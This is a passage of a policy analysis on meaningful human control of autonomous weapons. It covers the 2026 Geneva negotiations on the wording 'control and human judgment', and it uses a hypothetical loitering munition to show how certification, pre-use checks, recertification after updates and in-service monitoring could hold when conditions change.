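A review covers only the weapon's normal or expected use, because a soldier can misuse almost any lawful weapon, for instance by firing a rifle at a prisoner. Nobody knows during development who will be near the target on the day of a particular attack, so a review cannot determine whether that attack would cause excessive civilian harm. Article 57 of the protocol therefore also requires the people who plan and decide on an attack to verify the target, take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military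 advantage.

An autonomous weapon upsets this division of work because part of the verification happens inside the weapon after the commander has decided. Reviewers then have to ask in which surroundings the weapon recognizes targets well enough, and what the crew must be able to see and stop. If they record the answers as conditions of use, the review comes close to the certificate Cummings wants. A review that describes normal use only as "attacking enemy radars" will contain almost nothing about human control.

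### The Geneva text

The group of governmental experts negotiating on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its final report overnight on 4–5 September 2026. The report is non-binding and contains elements of a possible instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised these elements a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and set out how people exercise both and which measures help.

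The text must first establish which weapons it covers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record before the adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This is an advantage over the American directive's exemption for weapons with no mode "meant to" be autonomous, because a tester can check a capability.

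He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attack's planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of target, and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the system counts as autonomous. A munition that hunts for any radar of a given type would therefore count. The swarm chasing scattered tanks is still a difficult case, because somebody picked out the formation before it broke up.

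#### The order of the words

Earlier drafts had "human judgment and control", and the reversal was deliberate. The debate appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record. Israel objected to the old order because readers might take it to mean continuous human control over the operating weapon. Its delegate argued that people could also exercise judgment through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. Canada preferred the old order but accepted the new one, provided that people still determined how much control was necessary. Portugal insisted that control is inherently human, and Britain answered that human mechanisms are only one part of it.

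"Human" applied to both nouns in the old phrase but clearly applies only to judgement in the new one, so a programmed boundary could count as control if a person had judged it adequate. This helps designers of fast defensive weapons, who can often offer only control set in advance. But a government could also use the new phrase to call a weapon controlled when nobody can intervene.

Another proposed edit would have had people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Singapore called this impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC took a position between the two, holding that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A console test alone cannot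 establish that they can, because those circumstances exist only once somebody plans an attack.

#### Limits on target, duration and area

The group's 2023 report had already listed limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and scale, as well as appropriate training and instructions for operators. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the chair told delegates in the final week that part of the new list was essentially the 2023 language with clarifications.

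None of the draft's limits is numerical, and the ICRC observed that it gave no maximum area or operating time for a weapon. The ICRC did not object to this, but asked for two additions. The first would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as a tank or an air defence radar. A school, by contrast, is a military objective only while soldiers use it, and a weapon may arrive after they have left. The second would limit the number of engagements, which would be easy to test because the weapon can count its shots.

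Delegates disagreed about whether the measures were duties. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning safeguards into options, while Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The ICRC read "can" more strictly, to mean that the user must be able to impose the limit, even if they do not always do so. That reading makes the measure a system requirement, close to the one in NATO's draft about limiting a system's effects. Under Canada's reading, a state could apply only some of the measures to a given weapon.

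#### Training, displays and what disappeared

The most telling change for human factors was a small change in wording. The draft had asked states to ensure an understanding of how the weapon would behave. The chair replaced this with ensuring that its use and anticipated effects *can be understood*, because, he said, an understanding is difficult to ensure. This moved the duty from what the crew knows to what the system makes it possible for them to know. A clear manual might satisfy the new wording even if no one had read it. Of the elements he listed, this one comes closest to a rule on interfaces, but his summary mentions no standard for displays or training.

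Other material was cut at the end. On the Thursday of the last week, Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias. By Saturday morning, the references to reliability, predictability, explainability and traceability were gone, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch, which has an interest in the matter because it campaigns for a treaty, blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. But Austria also told the later meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

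These deletions remove most of what a tester could have checked. Engineers know how to measure reliability, and they can test predictability by asking operators to predict what the weapon will do. Without the references to design and development, the text mainly covers the weapon's use, by which time the display and the abort command are fixed.

### Who wanted what, and what they agreed in November

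Russia told the September meeting that existing law is sufficient and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. The United States sought flexibility on human judgement even in a non-binding text, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and that each state conducts legal reviews according to its own obligations. Its delegate added that nothing in the report requires a state to share source code or training data. An outside body could therefore check a certificate for a weapon that depends on machine learning only if the weapon's owner volunteered the evidence.

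Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate binding rules after the September session. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 parties. They took the demand to the convention's review conference in November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. Any party can block a decision, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules.

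On 21 November, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for an instrument in a General Assembly committee the month before. Weapon programmes will therefore have no international threshold for time, workload or training until at least 2028, and probably not afterwards either, since even the ICRC was not asking for fixed limits on area or duration.

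### A desert certificate in a town

Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, are a good test of the rival positions. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, lists Israel's Harpy and HAROP alongside guns such as MANTIS and Phalanx, though those guns stay with the base or ship they defend. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told AFP that he worries about munitions that dive on a radar, because the radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use (interview reproduced in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*).

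A hypothetical munition of this kind finds a radar by its signal and sends the operator a camera picture, and the operator has 12 seconds to call off the dive. An authority tests it in open desert. Each of 59 rested operators meets one wrong target, such as a civilian weather radar, at an unpredictable moment, and all 59 abort in time. The authority certifies that rested operators stop at least 95% of wrong attacks in open desert with a working data link. Three months later, a brigade uses the munition over a town while the enemy is jamming and the crew is in its eleventh hour on duty.

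| Evidence from the desert | Does it hold in the town? |
|---|---|
| The munition breaks off when it receives the abort command | Yes, if the command arrives |
| It shuts down when its time limit expires | Yes, since it uses its own clock |
| It stays inside its area | Only if it can navigate without the satellite signals the enemy is jamming |
| It recognises the radar's signal | Partly: the signal is the same, but buildings reflect it, and it reveals nothing about the clinic next door |
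| The operator has 12 seconds | Only while the picture keeps coming |
| Operators recognise wrong targets | No: the background is new and the crew is tired |
| The crew has completed its training | Yes, but the record doesn't show that they have practised over a town |
| The legal review found the weapon lawful in its expected use | Only if the reviewers had considered towns |

The surviving evidence is mostly about the machine, with most of the evidence about people lost, along with everything that depended on the radio link. Jamming can also mislead operators, which is worse than cutting the link. *Hollow Control*, a two-part article on the Lieber Institute's website, warns that operators can make the right decision on false information. If the enemy falsifies the munition's position, the operator may see a real radar but check it against a map of the wrong street.

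The losses multiply. Suppose that one launch in 100 goes towards a wrong target in the desert, and ten in 100 in the town. Suppose also that the link works 60% of the time in the last seconds, and that the tired crew recognises 70% of wrong targets when it has a picture. Wrong attacks completed per 100 launches are then:

desert: 1 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.05

town: 10 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.70) = 5.8

Any one of the three changes alone would have raised the desert figure by a factor of six to ten, and together they raise it by a factor of 116. A commander who knew that each condition was "somewhat worse" could easily underestimate the combined effect.

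If the munition breaks off by default whenever it loses the link, wrong attacks fall to 10 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 1.8 per 100 launches, still 36 times the desert figure. The brigade also loses 36 of its 90 attacks on genuine targets, so it would be under pressure to change the setting.

The certificate was still accurate for rested operators in open desert with a working link, but the brigade used the munition in other conditions. Cummings could fairly say that her method worked, because the certificate identified the conditions that no longer applied. Amoroso and Tamburrini could reply that a rule should have required a person to select each target as soon as a town came within reach, whatever the test scores. These answers are compatible, but neither a certificate nor a rule ensures that someone in the brigade's command post will compare what crews can do with what they must be able to do there,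 and refuse to use the munition if crews fall short.

### A check before use

The obvious compromise is for an authority to certify the weapon and its crews for stated conditions, and for the commander to confirm before each use that those conditions hold. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, makes a related argument that Pentagon policy should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Britain's delegation in Geneva also wanted judgement to come first, with control measures to put it into effect.

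For the munition, a useful check would be short:

- a drone flies the route and measures how often the link drops;
- the duty roster shows how long the crew has been awake;
- a recent image shows who lives and works near the target area;
- the crew judges ten recorded pictures, some of them of wrong targets.

The first three measure conditions directly, and any one of them would have stopped the brigade. The last is weaker because, as with the Patriot assessment, a sample of ten is too small to show that a crew is reliable, though it may identify an exhausted one.

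The scheme's main weakness is that the commander who checks the conditions also wants the strike. An armed force could reduce this conflict of interest by writing the limits into the certificate as numbers, for example a link that works 99% of the time and a crew on duty for less than eight hours. A commander could operate outside these limits only with permission from a superior, who would have to give written reasons. In a fast-moving battle, commanders may ask so often that granting permission becomes routine, and the number of permissions granted would be worth reporting.

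### Recertification after updates

A certificate also applies to only one version of the software. If a manufacturer updates the munition every month and each update requires a test with 59 fresh operators, the army needs 708 operators a year for one weapon. The army will either stop the updates, which leaves known faults in place, or stop testing them.

A sensible rule would depend on what the update changes. After an update to the radio software, engineers would need to repeat the abort trials, but no more operators would need to be tested. New recognition software would require repeating the operator test even if it makes fewer mistakes, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to see. Suppose a munition used to mistake water towers for military radars, which operators could easily spot, and now mistakes only civilian radars for them. It errs less often, but operators may catch a much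 smaller share of its errors.

Recertification that relies on change requests misses changes made by the enemy. A new jammer or a radar on a hospital roof alters the conditions as much as new software does, but nobody sends the certifying authority a change request. Reports from the field must therefore also be able to trigger a new test.

### Monitoring in service

Monitoring would supply those reports if units recorded the right things. Suppose the brigade launches 200 munitions over several months, 20 head for wrong targets, and operators stop 14 of those. The unit's records will show 14 successful interventions, which looks like evidence of human control, but the other six will appear as hits on enemy radars unless somebody examines them. Without that examination, the unit won't know the total was 20 and can't calculate the measure that matters, which is the share of misdirected munitions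 that operators stopped.

An outside team could review the recordings of a random fifth of all strikes. The chance of catching at least one of the six mistakes would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, provided that the reviewers recognise a mistake when they see it. Reviewing half would raise the chance to about 98%. The work is slow, but it needs no new technology because the munition already sends pictures.

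Volume makes it harder. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, while people still validate the targets. At two minutes each, 12,000 validations would take 400 hours, a full week's work for ten analysts. The article raises the question of when validation by exhausted staff stops being a real check. A commander could find out with little effort by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many are approved.

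### Whether a certificate would give cover to nominal control

Opponents of certification have a political worry as well as a technical one. Once an authority has certified that a weapon is under human control, the manufacturer can say it met the standard and the commander can say they used an approved weapon. The operator, who had a working abort button that trained people were certified as able to use successfully, is left to explain why the attack went ahead. Certification would then give official approval to control that exists only in name, and make the person with the least power to prevent the attack the easiest to blame.

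Both parts of this worry have precedents. The RAF had a safety case for the Nimrod, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown. Secrecy would make the problem worse, because armed forces are unlikely to publish what a crew failed to notice in a test.

But refusing to certify does not remove the cover. Governments already say that their weapons remain under human control, and they now have an agreed phrase for this, "control and human judgment". Unlike a general assurance, a narrow certificate sets conditions that can be broken. An investigator could use the munition's certificate against the brigade, because it specified desert, a working link and rested operators, and somebody chose to launch without any of them. This works only if the conditions are public, or at least available to an investigator from outside the chain of command, and the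 certificate lapses when they are not met. A certificate that merely declared the munition to be "under meaningful human control" would justify its critics' fears.
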